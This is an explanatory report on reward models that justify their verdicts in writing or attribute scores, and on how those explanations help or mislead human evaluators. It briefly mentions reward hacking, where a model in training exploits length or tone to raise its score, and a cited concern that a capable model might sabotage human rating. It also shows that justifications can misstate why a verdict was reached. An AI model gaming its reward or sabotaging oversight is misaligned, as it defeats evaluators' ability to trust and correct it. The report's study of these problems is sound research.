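# Reward models that explain themselves: how their justifications and scores help or mislead human evaluators

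## What is an explanation-producing reward model, and where does the human come in?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give responses that people like. They also use them to compare responses when there are too many for people to read. A typical reward model outputs only a number. More recent ones also explain the prediction, either in a written justification or in separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A person making the final judgement can read this explanation alongside the model's verdict.

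### One question, two answers

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, print a case small enough to hold in the head. A user writes "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Which is better? A does what the user asked. B names three animals where the user wanted two, though a reader who likes fuller answers might choose it anyway. (Strictly, neither "dolphin" nor "shark" is a species, which a stern reader could hold against both.)

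Preference data records people's choices between pairs of responses. Each item contains a prompt, the response a labeller chose and the one they rejected. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good response, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two responses before training.

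"Chosen" therefore means only that the labeller judged the response better than the alternative on the screen, and Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong. The pair also doesn't record why the labeller chose one over the other. One labeller may pick "Dolphin and shark" because it follows the instruction and another because it is short, but the data are the same.

### From choices to a score

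A scalar reward model learns from these pairs to attach one number to each response. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

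The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 (invented figures), the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 in 100 labellers would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the scores more strongly and raises B's relative to A's.

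The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.69, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. An evaluator who sees A's 1.2 next to a 0.4 can tell that the model ranks A higher, but not whether A is any good.

### The same case from different models

Two scalar reward models could both score a pair of responses 1.2 and 0.4, even if one rewards brevity and the other rewards following the instruction, so the scores alone don't show what is being rewarded. *RubricBench* (2026) connects this opacity with reward hacking, in which a language model in training picks up features such as length or tone that raise the score without improving the response. People build generative reward models partly to see what lies behind the score. These models write text, usually a justification followed by a verdict.

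Mahan and colleagues built one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Its explanation for the ocean question included the point that A "lacks depth and detail", but also that the user had asked for two species and B gave three, and its verdict was A. The researchers also prompted the same Llama model, without the extra training, to judge the case. That output covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, described B's information as fuller under several of these headings, and ended with B. The researchers count the first verdict as right and the second as wrong.

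The headings in the judge model's text can be traced to MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. Mahan and colleagues adapted their prompt from the MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints and which lists the same six factors in the same order. The MT-Bench prompt also tells the model to prefer the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, but this is not one of the six factors, and the judge model's text has no heading for it. Neither text includes the point about species. Both are fluent, and most of what each cites is true of the two responses, so an evaluator who read only one would find little in it to suggest the opposite verdict.

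An attribute-scoring model would return a short profile of scores for each response. The table shows the outputs side by side. The numbers are invented, and the written verdicts are shortened from the two real ones.

| Kind of model | Output for the ocean question |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A: 1.2. B: 0.4. |
| Generative reward model | B names three species where the user asked for two; A is brief but answers directly. Verdict: A. |
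| Judge model | Both are accurate; B is more comprehensive and more detailed. Verdict: B. |
| Attribute-scoring model | A: correctness 4, instruction-following 4, verbosity 0. B: correctness 4, instruction-following 2, verbosity 1. |

The attribute scores in the last row don't give a verdict until someone decides how much weight each attribute gets. How to combine the scores is a separate topic, as is how to train a model to write justifications when preference pairs contain none.

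Papers use these terms differently. Lambert treats "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for one thing, whereas in this report a judge model is a general language model that has only been prompted for the task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a separate numerical score. One version in Mahan and colleagues' paper is generative only in the technical sense that it outputs a single token naming the winner, without giving reasons.

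### Where a person enters

Human judgement can enter this arrangement at four points. Labellers make the choices the model learns from. Evaluators see the model's output when they decide individual cases. Auditors check a sample of the model's verdicts against careful human labels. Someone also has to decide what counts as good, by choosing the attributes, writing the judge prompt or drafting the labelling instructions.

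Cost explains much of the pressure to replace people at the first two points. Lambert says that collecting preference data well can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and many teams new to the work use feedback from AI models instead. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect people to remain involved even if models take over all the routine rating, because human input would still be needed to train the AI raters, test them and write the rules they apply. One of their reasons is that a capable model might sabotage the rating process. They also argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than any model on questions about human preferences.

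Of the four, the audit is the easiest to picture from their own experiment. They had 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model, each with a trusted human label as accurate or inaccurate, and their AI rater matched the label on 87.7% of them. An audit like this needs only the rater's verdicts. If a judge model also explains its verdicts, the auditor can check the explanations too, and might notice, for instance, that the model never considers whether a response followed the instruction.

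The rest of this report is mainly about people deciding individual cases with the model's help, because the explanation reaches them before their judgement is final and can change it for better or worse. Labelling can overlap with this. A labeller who reads a model's critique before choosing between two responses is also deciding a case with help, and the choice, with any error the critique caused, may become training data for the next reward model.

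### Two claims about explanations

Researchers commonly give two reasons for having a reward model write an explanation before it decides, that this makes the model more accurate and that it makes the human more accurate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) cites "greater interpretability and accuracy". By "interpretability", researchers hope for something like the second benefit, but the term is not a measure of human accuracy.

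The evidence for the first claim is substantial but mixed. When Mahan and colleagues prompted the untrained Llama model to reason before answering, instead of naming the winner at once, its agreement with the preference labels rose from 52.25% to 67.75% on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, and from 60.60% to 75.18% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Training narrowed the gap. On new cases like those in the training data, their scalar model, one-token model and best reasoning model all scored around 73 or 74%. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, the reasoning model scored 81.9% and the one-token model 78.9%. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) reports that, in creative writing, mathematics and code, a generative judge beat a scalar model trained on the same preference data.

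The advantage is not general, however. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, compared more than a dozen reward models on two benchmarks. On RewardBench, the best scalar model scored 93.8% and the best generative one 87.2%. On RM-Bench, which penalises models that are swayed by style, the best generative model scored 75.7% and the best scalar one 68.3%. Differences in size make the comparison harder to interpret, since the leading scalar model on RewardBench has 27 billion parameters and the leading generative one has 8 billion. Lambert himself says that generative models tend to trail on such tests.

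None of these results involves a reader. A generative model conditions its verdict on the text it has already written, so the text affects the verdict whether or not anyone reads it. Training can also give an evaluator slightly better verdicts with worse explanations. When Chen and colleagues trained a generative model with rewards for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on final preferences rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while the accuracy of its judgements on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

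A more accurate model also doesn't guarantee a more accurate human. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) explains why in a simple case. A person accepts the model's recommendation when the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise works the problem out alone. If the person's own accuracy is a, working alone subtracts λ from the payoff and a mistake subtracts β, a rational person accepts whenever confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For someone who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, that threshold is 0.75. Below it, the model's accuracy doesn't matter because the person ignores the recommendation. On one artificial dataset, the researchers trained a classifier to improve the pair's payoff. It was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard classifier, but the pair's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets,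 the average payoff fell, and all the experiments used a formula in place of a real person. The result shows that a less accurate model can make the pair more successful, but not how often this happens.

Evidence for the first claim is therefore not evidence for the second, which needs experiments with people. Those experiments need to measure more than accuracy. Suppose an evaluator is right 75% of the time alone and has a model that is right 85% of the time. If she copies every verdict, her accuracy rises by ten percentage points, even though the explanations did nothing for her except perhaps persuade her to copy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the general point that the combined accuracy of a person and a model doesn't show whether the person has become better at telling correct advice from incorrect or just accepts correct advice more often. It also cites a meta-analysis in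 which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing over the predictions alone. That analysis covers many kinds of AI assistance, so it is a reason for caution about reward models but doesn't settle whether their explanations help.

### Relying too much, too little or well

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and so doing worse than one would have done without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it more loosely as accepting incorrect advice, which also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. This group can be large. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people working without help were right only 61.5% of the time on the harder sentences, where the AI rater was wrong.

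Under-reliance is failing to benefit from the model when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions in teams with AI systems, measured both under-reliance and over-reliance. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

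Both definitions judge a decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that two cases may look identical to the evaluator even though the model is right on one and wrong on the other, and it seems odd to call the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate whenever the evaluator had reason to expect the model to do better. That is a fairer standard for judging a person, but the outcome still matters when judging an explanation, because an explanation is meant to help the evaluator tell such cases apart.

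Anchoring occurs when a suggestion someone has already seen influences their own judgement. It can happen even when the verdict is correct or the question has no right answer. For example, a labeller who would have marked a slight preference for "Dolphin and shark" may mark a strong one after reading a confident justification for it. One precaution is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this type reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

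Complementarity means that a human and a model together are more accurate than either alone. It is uncommon; *Knowing About Knowing* notes that in most studies the AI alone does much better than the pair. Jain and colleagues achieved it by dividing the work. Their AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority vote of their human raters on 80.6%, but on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the human raters did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The human raters in this comparison saw none of the AI's output, including its verdicts and reasons.

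## How do reward models learn to justify a verdict in writing?

Preference data record choices without reasons, so a developer who wants written justifications has to get them elsewhere. People could write them, but that is slow and expensive. A stronger model can write them instead, or the reward model can generate many judgements of its own and the developer can keep those that reach the right verdict.

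Con-J, a generative reward model from 2024, takes the last route. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it most fully, extending the group's *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* of October 2024. The leading models that followed use reinforcement learning instead of Con-J's training method, but they too learn mainly from labels that cover only the verdict.

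### Sampling and sorting judgements

Con-J starts out as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. Given a question and two answers, the model is prompted to write a rationale followed by the number of the better answer. It can do this before Con-J's training, but on creative writing it agrees with the human label only 53.6% of the time, little better than chance.

To improve the model, the researchers first sample eight judgements of each pair, with enough randomness that they can differ. They then classify a judgement as positive if its verdict matches the human label, and as negative if the verdict is wrong or missing. Each training example sets a positive judgement against a negative one for the same question.

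Often all eight judgements favour the same answer, which leaves nothing to contrast. The researchers therefore also tell the model in one prompt that the first answer is better, and in another that the second is, and ask for the rationale each time. One of these hints is right and the other wrong, so the two outputs form a contrasting pair. Without the hints, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0% to 77.4% on maths.

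If the label for the ocean question favours A, "Dolphin and shark", this procedure might sample three judgements. One picks A because the user wanted two species and B gave three. Another picks A because sharks are more exciting than whales. The third makes the sound point about the number of species but then picks B. The first two count as positive and the third as negative, because the procedure checks the verdict against the label but doesn't check the reasons.

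In hinted judgements, the model receives the verdict before it starts writing, so its text is an argument for that verdict and can't be a record of how the model chose it.

### The training objective

Con-J learns from the contrasting pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of one text relative to another. For each pair, the loss is:

ℓ = −log σ( η log [π(j⁺|p) / π₀(j⁺|p)] − η log [π(j⁻|p) / π₀(j⁻|p)] )

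Here p is the prompt, j⁺ is the positive judgement and j⁻ is the negative one. The model in training assigns probability π(j|p) to the whole text of a judgement j, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it π₀(j|p). The ratio π(j|p)/π₀(j|p) is above 1 when training has made the judgement more likely. The constant η sets how strongly the loss responds to such changes, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss has the same form as the penalty for a scalar reward model, but it uses the difference between two log-ratios instead of the difference between two scores.

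Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. With η at an illustrative value of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the positive judgement and halves that of the negative one.

The researchers add a second term, −log π(j⁺|p), with a weight of one millionth. DPO can reduce its loss by lowering the probabilities of both the positive and negative examples, as long as the negative example's probability falls faster. The extra term counteracts this. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on maths from 85.0% to 81.3% and made little difference elsewhere.

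Most of the improvement comes from the contrast between positive and negative judgements. A version that only imitated the positive judgements scored 54.6% on creative writing and 64.2% on maths, about one percentage point above the untrained model. Ye and colleagues suggest that such a model may learn the wording that judgements share without learning when each judgement applies. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some questions, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others.

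The loss covers the whole text, so training changes the reasons as well as the verdict. Phrases become more likely if they tend to appear in judgements that reach the correct verdict. This could improve the reasons, but only indirectly, and only if sound reasons lead to correct verdicts more often than unsound ones do.

### Did writing reasons make Con-J more accurate?

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and scalar models on the same three commercial datasets, with about 120,000 labelled pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for maths and code. One person labelled each pair and a second checked it. The table shows how often each model agreed with the labels on new pairs.

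| Model | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J trained to give only a verdict | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |

Con-J's advantage over the scalar model is statistically significant only in creative writing. Surprisingly, the version in the last row, which never writes a justification, is as accurate as the full one, so the justifications can't explain the advantage. The researchers suggest that the responses already contain the reasoning a judge would need. This is plausible for maths solutions that show their working, but less so for poems and headlines.

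The reasons did help when the training data were biased. The researchers took pairs of maths answers in which the preferred answer was right and the other wrong, and altered a growing share of them. To create a length bias, they added GPT-4o's restatement of the preferred answer to the end of it. To create a format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer in everyday language and the other in formal mathematical language. They then tested the models on pairs with the opposite bias, where a model that had learned to judge by length or format would pick the wrong answer.

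Con-J held up better than the scalar model. The version without justifications fell significantly behind the full one once more than 20% of training pairs were altered for format, or more than 33% for length. The two versions had similar average accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when every training pair had the length bias, both favoured longer answers, and the version without justifications did so much more. It was right 83.0% of the time when the preferred answer was longer and 47.1% when it wasn't, compared with 68.0% and 58.7% for the full version.

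Part of this resistance comes from the original language model. In one comparison on format-biased data, the original model was right on 85.6% of the cases where Con-J did better than the scalar model, and on 49.8% of the cases where Con-J did worse. Keeping the original model's judgements is useful when the labels are distorted, but Ye and colleagues point out that it could become a problem when the labels express values that differ from the model's.

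### More correct, less consistent

To find out whether the justifications improved during training on maths, the researchers had GPT-4o score justifications from versions of Con-J at different stages. It rated each one from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency, meaning whether it favoured the same answer as the verdict. As training continued, correctness rose and consistency fell. The researchers suspect that training on labels that cover only the verdict improves the model's choices faster than its reasoning.

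GPT-4o is a questionable grader for this. The 2024 paper relied on it alone, but the 2025 version adds a check by six graduate students, three of whom graded each of 100 cases. The students' agreement with one another on correctness was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o's agreement with their majority was 0.44, and only 0.13 on questions where it had itself picked the wrong answer, which the main analysis left out. When GPT-4o and the students disagreed on consistency, GPT-4o always gave the higher score.

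The students also scored Con-J higher on correctness, with an average of 3.47 compared with 2.95 for the untrained model. Their consistency scores fell from 2.91 to 2.87. GPT-4o's consistency scores fell too, but a drop of 0.04 in 100 cases is weak evidence by itself.

In one of the paper's maths cases, a correct verdict comes with a poor justification. Soldiers are building a line 2,000 metres long and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. The task is to find how much they must build on each of the two remaining days. They have built 1,050 metres, which leaves 950, or 475 a day. Answer 2 gives this figure, while Answer 1 gets 1,400 from the subtraction and concludes 700 a day.

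Con-J correctly picked Answer 2, but its justification described Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and credited Answer 2 with a slightly simplified expression and a correct result. The justification compared how the answers looked and missed the subtraction mistake in Answer 1, the only difference that matters. GPT-4o rated it 2 out of 5 for correctness. An evaluator who trusted the justification would believe that 700 was a good answer.

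Another case shows that the labels can be wrong. Asked to judge two answers for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021, Con-J chose "July 13" over "July 12" and praised the chosen answer's date subtraction. The paper marks this verdict as incorrect, but 13 July is the right date. If a label like this occurs in the training data, the sorting step treats sound judgements as negative examples, and training makes the model less likely to produce them.

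An inconsistent justification can at least be a sign that the verdict may be wrong. When GPT-4o scored a justification 1 or 2 for consistency, the verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Many of these justifications criticised both answers or praised "the answer" without saying which one. Ye and colleagues conclude that this vagueness often means the model can't judge the case, and that a person may need to look at it.

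They also gave Con-J's justifications to the untrained model, which then judged more accurately, especially when the justifications came from later in training. The model may simply have copied the verdicts, since a justification usually reveals which answer it favours. The study did not test whether the justifications help human readers, a question that other research addresses. The researchers hope the justifications will help people supervise AI systems, but leave the design of that supervision to later work.

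### Models that write a critique and then a score

Con-J's output ends in a choice between two answers. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built a model that critiques a single response in writing and then scores that response. In their illustration, the model writes that a response about improving reward models makes correct suggestions but omits an important one, and then gives the response a score of 0.379.

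Training takes three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques written by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques of the training responses. Finally, it learns to score each response from the response and its own critique, using the same Bradley–Terry penalty as scalar models. The second step matters because the model will have only its own critiques once it is in use. When the researchers used the larger model's critiques for the scoring step as well, average accuracy on RewardBench dropped by 5.60 percentage points for their 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

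This design supervises the reasons with another model's text. The same Llama model also chose the preferred responses, so people supplied neither the reasons nor the verdicts. The critic's quality makes a large difference. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a small reward model scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from a small chat model. *MM-RLHF* (2025) uses the same critique-then-score structure but bases the training critiques on human annotations.

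Ankner and colleagues report that their critique models, in two sizes, beat scalar models by 4.65 and 5.84 points on RewardBench. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, found almost no overall advantage on a wider set of tests. The 27-billion-parameter critique model they trained scored 68.7 overall, and a scalar model of the same size scored 68.6. The critique model did better on RMB, a broad benchmark of reward models, and worse on a test of whether answers are correct.

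As with scalar models, a score such as 0.379 means nothing to a human evaluator on its own. The final layer processes both the response and the critique, so the design doesn't guarantee that a harsh critique comes with a low score.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Since 2025, the main approach has been to train judges with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they decide. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict is right, which makes similar outputs more likely. Unlike Con-J, it keeps generating new judgements as it improves, so it isn't limited to learning from contrasts between judgements it produced before training.

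To reach a verdict on two answers, the reward model *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning question, such as one in maths or code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. For a chat question, it writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers on each one.

The model learns this format by imitating about 8,700 examples from stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As with Con-J's hints, those models were told which answer the label favoured before they explained why it was better. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for any other, whatever the reasoning contains. A further penalty keeps the model close to its state before this stage.

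DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes principles for judging responses to the question, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. In training, it receives a reward of +1 if its scores put the right response first and −1 if they don't. Because each run can produce different principles, users can sample several judgements and add up the scores. A second reward model can filter out poor judgements.

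Liu and colleagues also tried hints early in training. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique when the hint gave it the answer, especially on reasoning tasks, which they gave as one reason to use reinforcement learning. The hints that made Con-J much more accurate may have the same drawback.

The RM-R1 paper presents a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, as evidence that its model gives better reasons. A version trained by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage chose the first answer for its long and tidy list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, marked down the first answer for listing skin lesions and vision loss as typical symptoms, and chose the second, which matched the label. These criteria are more sensible, and an evaluator can see and question them. But the criticism of vision loss is doubtful,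 because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision problems are a recognised complication. A reader without medical knowledge would be unlikely to notice this.

### How much accuracy does reasoning add?

Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. The version trained to output only the answer averaged 77.4% across three benchmarks, and the reasoning version, RM-R1, averaged 81.2%. But only RM-R1 used reinforcement learning. In a cleaner comparison, both versions learned by imitation from about 9,000 examples, and the model scored 76.6% without reasoning and 79.2% with it.

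RM-R1's gain over the answer-only version ranged from 0.5 points on RewardBench to 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The table compares RM-R1 with the strongest scalar model and the strongest prompted judge in the same paper, and with DeepSeek-GRM.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 86.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
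| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 86.0% | not reported | 69.0% |
| RM-R1 32B | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

The scalar model still leads on RewardBench. RM-R1's largest lead over it is 8.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can resist being swayed by style. Another 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, built on a model that could already reason at length, scored 83.9% on RM-Bench. RM-R1's developers reported these figures in 2025, and general models much stronger than GPT-4o have appeared since.

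Longer reasoning seems to help more than a brief justification. In one comparison on RM-Bench in *Think-RM* (2025), a scalar model scored 66.3%, models that wrote short reasons scored about 68.8%, and a model that reasoned at length scored 72.4%. The last model's outputs were four to sixteen times as long as the short ones, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) warns that long reasoning may also lead to overthinking, and presents a model that can switch between a fast mode and a slow one. Longer outputs also take human evaluators more time to read, which the benchmarks don't measure.

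It is less clear how much developers need to show the model what good reasoning looks like. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports strong results from reinforcement learning without any example reasoning. In the RM-R1 experiments, reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5%. The full procedure, which also gave the model examples to imitate and told it to write criteria, raised the score to 91.4%.

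Better justifications may improve the verdicts. In a small pilot by Ye and colleagues, a version of Con-J trained on judgements whose justifications GPT-4o had given full marks reached 67.6% accuracy. A version trained on the same number of judgements with lower-marked justifications reached 64.3%. More recent methods, including *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *EnGRICH* (2026), also compare the model's critiques with ones that people wrote.

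## How do attribute scores break a judgement into parts?

A written justification can cover several qualities of a response without showing how much each one counted. An attribute-scoring model gives each quality its own number, and a formula combines the numbers into an overall score. To learn to score each quality, the model needs training data in which someone has rated them separately, and ordinary preference pairs don't contain such ratings.

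### Who rates the attributes?

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which about 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness means including all the pertinent facts without errors, so a response that contains nothing false can still lose points for leaving out a pertinent fact. Coherence covers consistency and clarity, complexity is intellectual depth, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

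The labellers rated each response on a written scale instead of choosing between two responses. A correctness score of 4 therefore means something on its own, unlike a scalar reward model's score.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor dataset in which at least three people rated each of 21,362 responses. The table shows how closely each attribute follows helpfulness and how well the labellers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

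| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement rose partly because the researchers clarified the guidelines and partly because they discarded about half of all the annotations, including many that disagreed with the rest. Agreement on coherence may be low simply because nearly every response was coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), which leaves little variation for labellers to agree about. This doesn't explain the low agreement on complexity and verbosity, where the averages are near the middle of the scale.

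A language model can also supply the ratings. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received a written description of each score and four responses to the same prompt together, and had to give a rationale. A reward model trained on the average of the four ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time across four test sets, compared with 69.9% for one trained on a single overall rating. Most of the difference came from one test set. Cui and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had given the overall ratings one response at a time, so the advantage may come from rating the responses side by side rather than from splitting up the judgement.

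### How ArmoRM turns attributes into a verdict

ArmoRM is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that combines ratings from people and from models. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict 19 attributes from eight datasets, including the five in HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback.

They started with an existing scalar reward model and removed its final layer. What remains turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, f(x, y). A new regression layer, W, converts this list into one score per attribute:

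r(x, y) = Wᵀ f(x, y)

Training fits W by minimising the squared difference between these predictions and the ratings in the data. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss includes only the ratings each response has.

A second network, the gating layer, takes only the prompt and produces a weight gᵢ(x) for each attribute i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety is meant to count heavily when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer, and very little when a student wants help with algebra.

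The attribute scores need a correction before the model adds them up, because most of them rise with verbosity. The researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They choose λᵢ so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback, the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity. The final score is the weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) r′ᵢ(x, y)

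The gating layer learns its weights from preference pairs in ten datasets, with the same Bradley–Terry penalty that scalar models use. So people influence the weights only indirectly, through their choices between responses.

The correction is a hidden negative weight on verbosity, of size Σᵢ gᵢ(x)λᵢ. Suppose, for illustration, that correctness has a weight of 0.6 and a λ of 0.2, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and a λ of 0.5. Each point of verbosity then lowers the response's score by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 points. An evaluator who saw only the two weights wouldn't know about this penalty. Each λᵢ is also the same for every prompt, so it doesn't adjust for questions that need a long answer.

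On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM was also trained on more data than the scalar model, so the gain isn't due to the attributes alone.

### The same scores, two verdicts

In this invented example, a model scores two responses on correctness, helpfulness and brevity. Response A gets 4, 3 and 2, and response B gets 3, 4 and 4. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the totals are:

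A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.5

B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4

A wins, but if the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B wins by 3.6 to 3.2. The last two columns of the table show how much each attribute adds to A's lead, which is the attribute's weight multiplied by the difference in scores.

| Attribute | A | B | Lead with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Lead with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
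| Correctness | 4 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Brevity | 2 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | +0.1 | −0.4 |

A scalar model would report only the totals, 3.5 and 3.4. With the attribute scores, an evaluator can see that A leads only because of its correctness score, and can check whether B contains an error that A avoids. If it doesn't, and both responses deserve a 4 for correctness, B wins under either set of weights. The evaluator can also see how easily the first verdict could change. A one-point mistake in a helpfulness score moves the total by 0.3, three times A's lead, and HelpSteer2 kept responses on which labellers' helpfulness ratings differed by as much as two points.

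The winner now depends on how much correctness matters compared with the other two qualities. A wins only if the weight on correctness is greater than the weight on helpfulness plus twice the weight on brevity. No fact about the responses can settle what the weights should be. Someone checking a medical leaflet and someone choosing a quick reply to a friend could agree on all six scores and still want different winners. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which measured 87 attributes, found that judge models could likewise agree about which response had more of an attribute and still pick different winners overall.

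Developers may choose weights for technical reasons. To train chatbots with the HelpSteer2 reward model, its developers used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because this combination best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones on RewardBench. Complexity and verbosity had no weight, so if A and B were equally coherent, A would win by 0.15 points and B's brevity wouldn't help it. An evaluator who uses these weights accepts the priorities of whoever labelled RewardBench.

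A judge model that lists attribute scores before its verdict might not use any fixed weights. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judge models state a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and overall. The overall preferences favoured completeness and style, although the instructions didn't ask for this. In ArmoRM, by contrast, the total always follows from the scores, the weights and the length correction.

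### Do the scores measure different things?

A weighted sum of attribute scores can be exact and still mislead if the score labelled "correctness" measures something else. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so either accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The ratings may be accurate, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. But pairs like A and B, where one response is more correct and the other more helpful, are therefore rare in the data, and a model has few chances to learn the difference. The weights are also harder to interpret, because moving weight from correctness to helpfulness would look like a major change of priorities but change few verdicts on such data.

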